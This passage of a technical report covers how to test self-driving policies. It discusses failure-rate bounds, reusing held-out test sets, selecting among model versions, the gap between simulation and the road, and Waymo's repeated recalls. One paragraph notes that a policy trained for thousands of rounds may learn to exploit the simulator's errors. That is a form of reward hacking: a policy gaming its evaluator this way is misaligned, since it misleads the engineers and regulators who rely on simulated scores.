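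This is a failure rate per scenario. nuPlan's scenarios last 15 seconds, so in ordinary traffic a 1% rate would mean about one failure every 25 minutes. The rate is also an average, so it can hide a rare situation that the policy always fails. If mobility scooters appear in 0.5% of scenarios and the policy hits every scooter, the policy still has a 22% chance of passing all 300 scenarios. Measuring the rate of rare failures takes much more testing. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to demonstrate a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers.

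The calculation assumes that the draws are independent, so ten variants of one recording don't count as ten scenarios. It also assumes that the policy doesn't depend on the draws. Suppose the policy fails 12 of the 300 scenarios, and the developer trains it on those 12 until it passes them all. With 300 passes, the formula would again give 1%, but if the policy only memorised those 12 scenarios, it still fails about 4% of new ones.

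Scenarios that an earlier version failed are a biased sample, like World Engine's failure-prone test scenes, even if the new version never trained on them. Suppose the old version fails 10% of all traffic scenarios, and the new version passes 95% of a random sample of those failures. The failures that remain make up only 0.5% of all traffic. But the sample contains nothing from the other 90%, some of which the new version may now fail. If it fails 3% of those scenarios, its overall failure rate is 3.2%, and most of its failures are in the group that the developer didn't test. To estimate the overall rate, the developer has to sample both groups and weight each group's failure rate by its share of traffic.

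### The scenario approach

Keeping test scenarios out of training is costly when scenarios are scarce. Giuseppe Calafiore, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti developed a theory, the scenario approach, in which the same random cases can shape a decision and also support a guarantee about it. A "scenario" in this theory is any random case that adds a constraint. The decision $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and the problem is

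$$\min_x \; f(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x,\delta_i)\le 0,\quad i=1,\dots,N$$

where $f$ is a cost and $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N$ are independent random scenarios. The violation probability $V(x)$ is the chance that $x$ breaks the constraint from a new one.

Suppose a developer wants to set one speed for passing parked vans, as high as possible while still letting the car stop in time in all of 300 random scenarios. Each scenario has a highest speed from which the car can stop in time, so the answer is the lowest of these 300 limits. At that speed, the car would fail to stop in time in a new scenario only if the new limit were lower still. Each of the 301 scenarios is equally likely to have the lowest limit, so the chance that the new one does is 1 in 301, or 0.33%. The guarantee is this strong because one scenario determined the speed, and deleting the other 299 would not change it.

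With more numbers to choose, more scenarios can affect the answer. If the problem is convex, at most $d$ of them do. Convexity means roughly that any mixture of two acceptable decisions is also acceptable, and that the cost has no separate valleys. The theorem for convex problems is

$$\mathbb{P}\{V(x^*) > \varepsilon\} \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}$$

where $x^*$ is the best decision that satisfies all $N$ constraints. With $d=1$ and $N=300$, the limit at 95% confidence is again 1%, the same as for 300 passes on fresh tests. With $d=10$ it is about 5%. The number of scenarios required grows in proportion to $d$ and to $1/\varepsilon$ but only logarithmically with the confidence demanded, according to *Scenario optimization with certificates and applications to anti-windup design* (2014). High confidence is therefore cheap, and extra parameters are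 expensive.

World Engine's small policy has 58.3 million parameters, so a 1% limit would take about 5.8 billion random scenarios even if its training were a convex problem. Driving isn't convex, because steering left or right around an obstacle may both be safe while the average of the two hits it.

### Problems that are not convex

Later work replaced the number of parameters with a quantity measured after the fact. The complexity $s$ is the size of the smallest group of scenarios that would have produced the same decision on its own. Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, restate the result. With confidence $1-\beta$, the violation probability is at most $1-t$, where $t$ solves

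$$\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{m=s}^{N-1}\binom{m}{s}t^{\,m-s} = \binom{N}{s}t^{\,N-s}$$

For 1,000 scenarios and 95% confidence, the limit is 1.4% if $s=5$, 3.6% if $s=20$ and 13% if $s=100$. The number of parameters no longer appears, so in principle the result covers large networks.

Finding $s$ is difficult. In convex problems, the scenarios that matter are usually those whose constraints the decision only just satisfies. Without convexity, a scenario can matter even when the car is far from breaking its constraint. Suppose a lorry comes the other way in one scenario, so the best plan is to wait behind the van, far from the lorry. Without that scenario, the best plan is to overtake. Finding such cases may require removing scenarios one at a time and solving the whole problem again each time, which for a driving policy means retraining it. The complexity can also be as large as $N$, and then the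 limit is 100%.

*Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) uses a count that is easier to compute, which includes every scenario that changes any step of the optimisation. This count overstates the complexity but keeps the guarantee valid. It would be useless for a neural network, because nearly every training scenario shifts the weights a little and so would be counted.

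The theorem also assumes that at least one decision satisfies every constraint and that a single one of these is best. Neural training often leaves some scenarios failed, and the policy it produces varies with the random seed. The theorem's assumption that scenarios are independent random draws doesn't hold for a collection of past failures either, because each scenario was included because an earlier policy failed it.

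### Training on the worst failures with a guarantee

Paccagnan and colleagues found a way to keep the guarantee for any training method, including neural networks, by controlling which scenarios the policy trains on. Their procedure, Pick-to-Learn, starts with a random pool of scenarios and a policy that hasn't trained on them:

1. Run the current policy on every scenario in the pool that it hasn't trained on.
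2. If it passes them all, stop.
3. Otherwise, add the worst failure to the training set, retrain and return to step 1.

The same equation gives the limit on the failure rate, with $s$ replaced by the number of scenarios picked. If the policy trains on 20 of 1,000 scenarios and then passes the other 980, its failure rate is at most 3.6% with 95% confidence. Retraining can start from the previous network. A variant that picks several failures at a time has similar guarantees.

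This is close to what developers already do with failures, but the guarantee can be loose. In a simple control task with 128 examples, the guaranteed limit on the rate of exceeding the cost threshold averaged 29.4%, while the true rate was 16.4%. PAC-Bayes, an established alternative, did slightly worse on both, with a limit of 35.3% and a true rate of 17.9%.

The limit is also never lower than the share of the pool that the policy trained on. World Engine flagged about a tenth of its scenes as failures, so training on all those failures would leave the limit above 10% however well the policy drove afterwards. Its policy had in any case already imitated the whole pool. The procedure also doesn't allow a developer to watch the failures and then rewrite the reward, because the new reward would give the policy information from scenarios that aren't included in the count.

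### Choosing the best of 20 versions

Training usually produces many versions of a policy, and the developer keeps the one with the best score. Suppose 20 versions all have a true pass rate of 90%, and the developer scores each on 200 scenarios. If the errors are independent between versions, each score has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{200}} \approx 2.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

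The highest of 20 such scores is on average a little under two standard deviations above the true rate, so the winning policy scores about 94%. It would pass 90% of fresh scenarios, like the others. If a developer applied the formula for a single test to the winner's 12 failures in 200 scenarios, they would conclude with 95% confidence that the policy's failure rate is at most 9.6%, which is below the true rate of 10%.

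Versions saved during one training run tend to fail the same scenarios, which reduces the bias. A larger test also reduces it, and with 2,000 scenarios the winner would score about 91%. The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of scenarios and report its score on a separate set.

### How reuse wears out a test set

A second set helps only until developers start acting on its results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. Because the labels were random, no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new examples. They kept only features whose correlation with the label had the same sign and was large enough in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier.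 It scored over 63% on both sets.

Developers of driving policies run the same risk if they keep every change that improves the held-out score, because the small errors from hundreds of such choices add up.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, a program through which the developer queries the held-out data. For each query, such as a version's pass rate, their algorithm Thresholdout compares the answers on the training and held-out sets. If they are close, it returns the training answer, so the developer learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the experiment with random labels.

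The proof requires far more data than the experiment used. Its formula gives about 55 million held-out scenarios for answering 100 questions to within five percentage points, with a budget of ten and 95% confidence. The experiment worked with a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires, but it covered only one artificial problem.

A driving team may find it more practical to ask only yes-or-no questions, an idea behind Dwork and colleagues' second algorithm, SparseValidate. Suppose a developer submits up to 20 versions, learns only whether each passed every sealed scenario, and stops at the first yes. Each new version can depend only on the fact that the earlier ones failed, so the chances of a mistaken yes add up. To keep the total at 5%, each test can have only a 0.25% chance of a mistaken yes, which takes about 600 passes in 600 instead of 300 in 300 for the same 1% limit.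 The developer can use the same 600 scenarios all 20 times.

The drawback is that a negative result comes without an explanation. Developers will want to see what went wrong, but once they have looked at a scenario, it belongs in the training set or among the regression tests, and they have to replace it with a new one.

### Whole logs and unseen cities

A sealed test set can also be too similar to the training data. Neighbouring moments from one drive share the same street, weather and road users, so a developer should keep each drive entirely in training or entirely in testing. The same applies to variants of one scenario.

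Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, measured how much the split matters. They repeatedly retrained DiffusionDrive, using a learned critic to choose the best of its 20 proposed plans for each training scene. The training scenes came from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and the sealed set contained 16,685 moments from drives in Boston. The table shows the changes in PDM score, which ranges from 0 to 1, for policies retrained from the publicly released version.

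| Test scenes | Change in PDM score |
|---|---|
| The training loop's own evaluation scenes | +0.047 to +0.058 |
| Unseen logs from the training cities | −0.064 to −0.038 |
| Boston | −0.107 to −0.075 |

The policies seemed to improve by about five points but had got worse. A more accurate score wouldn't have revealed this. Eight of the 15 retrained policies still passed the acceptance test when Huang and colleagues used the true PDM scores on the loop's own scenes. About 70% of the gap between the loop's scenes and Boston already appeared on unseen logs from familiar cities, so splitting by log would have caught most of the problem without data from a new city.

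In SealedLoop, the framework Huang and colleagues propose, results on the sealed set determine whether a new version replaces the old one. Both versions drive the same sealed logs, and a sequential test updates a confidence interval for the difference in their scores after each log. The test accepts the new version once the whole interval is above zero, rejects it once the whole interval is below, and keeps the old version if neither happens before the data run out. These intervals, unlike ordinary ones, are wide enough to allow for repeated checking. When Huang and colleagues checked an ordinary interval after every ten logs on data with no real improvement, they accepted 5.9% of candidates instead of the intended 2.5%.

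On 76 pairs of policies whose true difference in Boston was known, the sequential test accepted 11 of 12 real improvements and none of 59 losses. In a training loop that did improve, using the sealed test raised the score from 0.638 to 0.674, while using the learned critic raised it only to 0.649. But a test using true scores on the loop's own scenes reached 0.689, because it also accepted small gains that the sealed test left undecided. Evidence from familiar scenes is misleading only when the gains don't carry over to unfamiliar ones, and the developer can't know whether they do without testing on some unfamiliar scenes.

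The Boston set wasn't fully held out, because Huang and colleagues had used 3,731 of its scenes to choose the starting policy. Repeating the 45 decisions without those scenes changed only 2 of them and led to no acceptances.

### New kinds of scenario and coverage

Random draws and sealed logs both test a policy on the kinds of traffic that somebody recorded. A developer can test it on an unfamiliar kind by holding that kind out of training, for example by training on pedestrians behind vans and testing on cyclists behind hedges. Huang and colleagues cite Fail2Drive, a benchmark built for such tests, on which driving models' success rate fell by 22.8%. Holding out one type is only a single trial, though, so a good result with cyclists is limited evidence of how the policy would handle horses.

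Coverage measures show which types of scenario are missing. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues describe each stretch of driving by features such as a left turn, oncoming traffic or a pedestrian crossing. With $n$ independent yes-or-no features there are $2^n$ classes of scenario. Three features give eight classes, so a log with only one of them has 12.5% coverage. Some combinations are impossible, such as overtaking without a second lane, so the method arranges the features in a tree and counts only feasible combinations. It can then list the classes that never occurred, and a developer can build scenarios for them.

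The number of classes grows rapidly as features are added. Twenty independent features give more than a million classes, and 300 scenarios could cover at most 0.03% of them. A high coverage percentage may therefore mean only that few features were chosen. The same is true of tests derived from a written rule. In STADA, Saha and colleagues limit how many vehicles and other objects a scene may contain, and a higher limit creates more distinct situations to cover.

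A policy can also be unsafe in a class of situations that the tests cover. One pass in the class "left turn, oncoming traffic, pedestrian" tests only one of countless combinations of speed and timing. Coverage is most useful for finding situations that the tests omit. Random testing is better for estimating a failure rate, but it seldom produces the rare combinations that a coverage report lists as missing. A developer therefore has reason to use both and to report the results separately.

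### From the simulator to the road

All these limits apply to simulated traffic. A simulator can also miss failures that happen on the road, which creates false confidence, or produce failures that don't happen there, which creates false alarms. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and found that only 61 reported more than one family of measurements, such as sensor realism together with driving behaviour. Studies therefore often show that images became more realistic without showing that test verdicts became more accurate.

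*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) directly compared pass/fail verdicts from simulation with those from a small-scale car on an indoor track. One driving system steered from camera images and another from laser measurements. The researchers also tested mixed reality, in which the real car drives with virtual objects added to its real sensor data. In three of the six comparisons, every run passed in both simulation and reality. The table shows how many runs failed in the other three.

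| System and test | Real track | Simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, avoiding obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Laser, avoiding obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The simulator was wrong in both directions. When the researchers gave the laser system the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs on the real track too, so the simulator had missed errors in perception. Mixed reality reproduced the real failure counts, which suggests that realistic sensor data mattered most here. The samples are small, and driving a model car indoors is very different from driving on a street.

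Huang and colleagues made the best recent measurement with a full-size vehicle. They compared the two published versions of ReCogDrive, one trained by imitation and the other trained further by reinforcement learning on the PDM score. In simulation, the reinforcement learning version scored 0.904 and the imitation version 0.861. In November 2026, both versions drove an electric van along a 144-metre route with a left curve, in pairs of back-to-back drives. The safety driver didn't know which version was driving.

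The version trained by reinforcement learning got further in all six pairs, averaging 51.6 metres before the safety driver intervened, compared with 41.2 metres for the other version. If the two were equally good, it would win all six pairs 1.6% of the time. The simulator therefore seems to have ranked them correctly. But neither version completed the route in any of its drives, which could not have been predicted from a score of 0.904. Neither had trained on data from this van, so the unfamiliar vehicle and camera may explain part of the failure. The result also mainly concerns one curve.

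Some companies report much closer agreement. Waabi, which develops self-driving lorries, compares how its system drives in simulation and on the road in the same situation. Its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, puts the simulator's realism score at 99.7%, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*. This is the right way to compare them, but an average can hide important differences. If a simulated lorry matches the real one for a whole drive except for braking half a second late, the average hardly changes, but the test result may. In the same article, the robotics professor Missy Cummings warns against using simulated data both to build such simulators and to validate them.

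Paired tests also limit what simulated passes can prove about the road. A policy fails on the road either where it also fails in simulation or where it passes in simulation, so

$$P(\text{fails on road}) \;\le\; P(\text{fails in simulation}) + P(\text{passes in simulation, fails on road})$$

With 300 simulated passes, the first term on the right is at most 1%. To limit the second term, the developer has to run randomly chosen scenarios both in simulation and on the road. If 60 such pairs contain no false pass, the second term is at most 4.9%, and the total is at most about 6%, with at least 90% confidence. More simulation could lower the total by only one percentage point. If the policy had passed all 60 road tests, those tests alone would have given a limit of 4.9%.

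Simulation reduces road testing only if the developer measures the gap between simulated and real driving once and assumes it stays the same for later versions. That assumption is reasonable after a small change to the policy, but riskier after thousands of rounds of training in the same simulator, because the policy may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

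## Repeated failures after software fixes in robotaxi fleets

A robotaxi fleet tests every new version of its software on the road, over far more miles than any research team can drive. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whereas Huawei's retrained policy drove only about 200 km. At Waymo's rate, a fault that occurs once in a million miles shows up about twice a week. Waymo also has to report safety defects to NHTSA, so outsiders can follow some failures through several software fixes.

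### Waymo's training loop

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a Driver, a Simulator for training and testing the Driver, and a Critic that evaluates its driving. All three start from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. Waymo adapts this model to each task, then trains smaller, faster models to imitate the large adapted ones.

In what Waymo calls the inner loop, the Driver learns by reinforcement learning in the Simulator. The outer loop starts from failures on the road:

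1. The Critic searches the logs of driverless trips and flags poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better behaviour for the flagged events and adds it to the Driver's training data.
3. The changed Driver drives in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the fix worked.
4. Waymo releases the new version if its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

This is the same basic process as in World Engine, except that most of the logs come from the Driver's own trips rather than from human drivers. Waymo gives no figures for how many variants of a failure it generates or how often a fix fails the retest.

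The Critic checks for unsafe and illegal driving, as well as rough braking and awkward turns. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that without a Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". A separate judge is a sensible precaution, but this one shares a foundation model with the Driver. If that model doesn't recognise a row of cones as a lane closure, the Driver may enter the lane and the Critic may fail to flag the error.

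Suppose the Critic misses one failure in five. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses the same fault ten times in a row is about one in ten million. But if the Critic shares the blind spot that caused the fault, it can miss all ten cases. The Simulator comes from the same foundation model, so the retest may not reveal the problem either.

The Critic has some independence from the Driver. Waymo trains it for a different task, and because it works on recordings, it could use what happened after the Driver's decision, though Waymo doesn't say whether it does. One way to measure its independence would be to count how many of the failures reported by police, passengers and road crews it had already flagged.

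During the drive, a separate AI system called the onboard validation layer checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. It acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls the layer independent, but also says its foundation model outputs signals for validating paths. A path can pass between two cones without breaking any physical limit, so the layer would have to detect that the lane is closed to reject it.

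### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones 13 times*. The 13 drives into construction zones appear in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the form Waymo used to report the defect. The later entries in the table come from a second recall, reported in Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

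| Dates in 2026 | Known entries | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6, past ramp closure signs in Phoenix | restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| May 18 | 7, between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area | restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software from June 16 to 29 |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | updated the software on November 6 |
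| November 9 | 3, into lanes closed off with cones | stopped freeway driving and filed a recall on November 19 |

Waymo said its vehicles entered construction zones in May because the software had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Waymo's safety board decided on June 8 to issue a recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA dates the company's report June 12. The version of the report filed on June 17 described the remedy only in general terms, and Waymo added the details on July 2. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the vehicle if it might be in one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned roadworks and gave remote staff more ways to help a vehicle that had entered a zone. It began resuming freeway driving on June 25.

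The April measures addressed missed signs on ramps. A month later, vehicles drove through gaps between cones. Practising variants of a missed ramp sign would not have prepared the Driver for this, because none of those variants has the vehicle already on the freeway and swerving away from something else into a closed lane. The June update addressed the gaps between cones, but on November 9 three vehicles again entered lanes closed off with cones.

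The number of entries doesn't show whether the June update helped, because Waymo's filings on the June recall don't give the number of closed lanes the fleet encountered, which is needed to calculate a rate. The entries are also not independent. Five of the April entries happened on one day, and all seven May entries happened on another. When every vehicle runs the same software, one confusing closure can lead each vehicle that reaches it to make the same mistake. The first 13 entries may therefore reflect only three or four separate failures.

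The entries on November 9 are similarly weak evidence about the update three days earlier. Eight entries in 37 days is an average of 0.65 every three days. If entries were independent and the update changed nothing, the chance of at least one more entry within three days would be 48%. The chance would be 28% if the update halved the rate and 6% if it cut it by 90%. The update probably didn't come close to solving the problem, but it may have reduced it.

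That update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The wording suggests that Waymo was at least partly trying to keep vehicles away from closures rather than training the Driver to handle them. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of the system, while the June recall covered only the fifth.

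California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then suspended freeway trips nationwide. Besides the construction zones, Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* describes a robotaxi that tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic. In late November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

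Keeping the vehicles off freeways reliably prevents this failure but does not improve the Driver. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), vehicles on faster roads might also slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. Waymo's first response was similar to the freeway restriction. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy, according to NHTSA's acknowledgment of the recall. Fewer failures after such a change are not evidence that the policy drives better. The same caution applies to the June recall, which combined new software with better information about planned roadworks.

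### School buses

The school bus recall began with a clearer fault. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's vehicles stopped or slowed for the bus but sometimes set off again too early. The software already had a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses, and Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus and moved it on.

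Each module may have worked as intended, so tests of the separate modules could have missed the fault. A test of the whole system could also have missed it if the run ended once the vehicle had stopped. The pass condition needed to cover the whole period until the bus had switched off its lights and pulled in the arm. Waymo doesn't say in the filing which tests the release had passed.

The first known case was on September 22. After noticing an increase in such events, Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and wrote a fix that prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. The fix passed validation and reached all affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions from this fault. It filed the recall on December 10, after the vehicles had the new software.

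By December 12, school officials in Austin had pointed to at least three violations after the update, according to The Washington Times (2025). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is confidential and quotes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March.

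Vehicles continued to pass stopped school buses after the update, and most of the incidents came after it, but the update may still have reduced the rate. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and the period after the fix was much longer. If there were ten incidents a month for two months and then five a month for six months, 60% would come after a fix that had halved the rate.

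At least one of the later cases had a different immediate cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin was the first to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it. These preliminary findings are from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Driver had stopped correctly, so more practice at stopping would not have prevented the error. A simulation of the Driver alone would have missed it, because the wrong answer came from a person.

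In both cases, a software fix was followed by further incidents and renewed attention from regulators. Waymo traced the school bus fault to one release and corrected that mechanism, and the later school bus incidents may have other causes. In the freeway case, however, the wording Wilkins quotes for the November fault, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, closely resembles one of the causes Waymo gave in June.

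The public record doesn't show whether Waymo used reinforcement learning on the failed scenarios for any of these fixes. The filings describe what the new software should do, but not how Waymo produced it. The engineers may also have trained the Driver on corrected examples, changed rules by hand or combined several methods. These cases are therefore evidence of how hard it is to make a fix work beyond the situations that prompted it, but not evidence for or against a particular training method.

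Waymo filed another recall on November 19, this one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision in which a vehicle obeyed an officer who then temporarily disappeared from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the software update for this problem on November 6, too recently to tell whether the fix will last.

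### The crash record and the decision to release

Waymo's overall crash record is very good by the company's own figures. In June 2026 it reported one thirteenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers over more than 170 million miles, according to TNW. Rivers cites a more recent figure of 95% fewer serious crashes, or one twentieth as many. Even if these comparisons considerably overstate Waymo's safety, the fleet would still be safer than human drivers by this measure.

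Repeated entries into closed lanes don't contradict that record. Waymo says none of the 11 entries in October and November led to a collision or injury, so the crash figures don't include them. The record also provides little evidence about freeway driving, because the fleet drove more than 100 million of its miles before public freeway rides began.

But 11 entries without a collision are weak evidence that such entries are safe. If the entries were independent, a collision rate as high as 24% would still be consistent with that record at 95% confidence. California's regulator called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because its vehicles had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The regulator was judging that one situation, while the crash record averages over all of the fleet's driving.

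Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before releasing safety-relevant software. They cover the system's performance, known risks and the monitoring needed to catch new ones. A steering committee and a safety board oversee the release decision. The standard is "absence of unreasonable risk", which allows some remaining risk. Before deciding on the school bus recall, for example, the safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

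A software version can meet a standard of this kind and still make mistakes that few human drivers would. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones In the Process* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that documented hundreds of incidents, including vehicles that blocked emergency crews or drove into floodwater. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is a fair point about overall risk, but a road crew's safety depends on how often the vehicles enter closed lanes.
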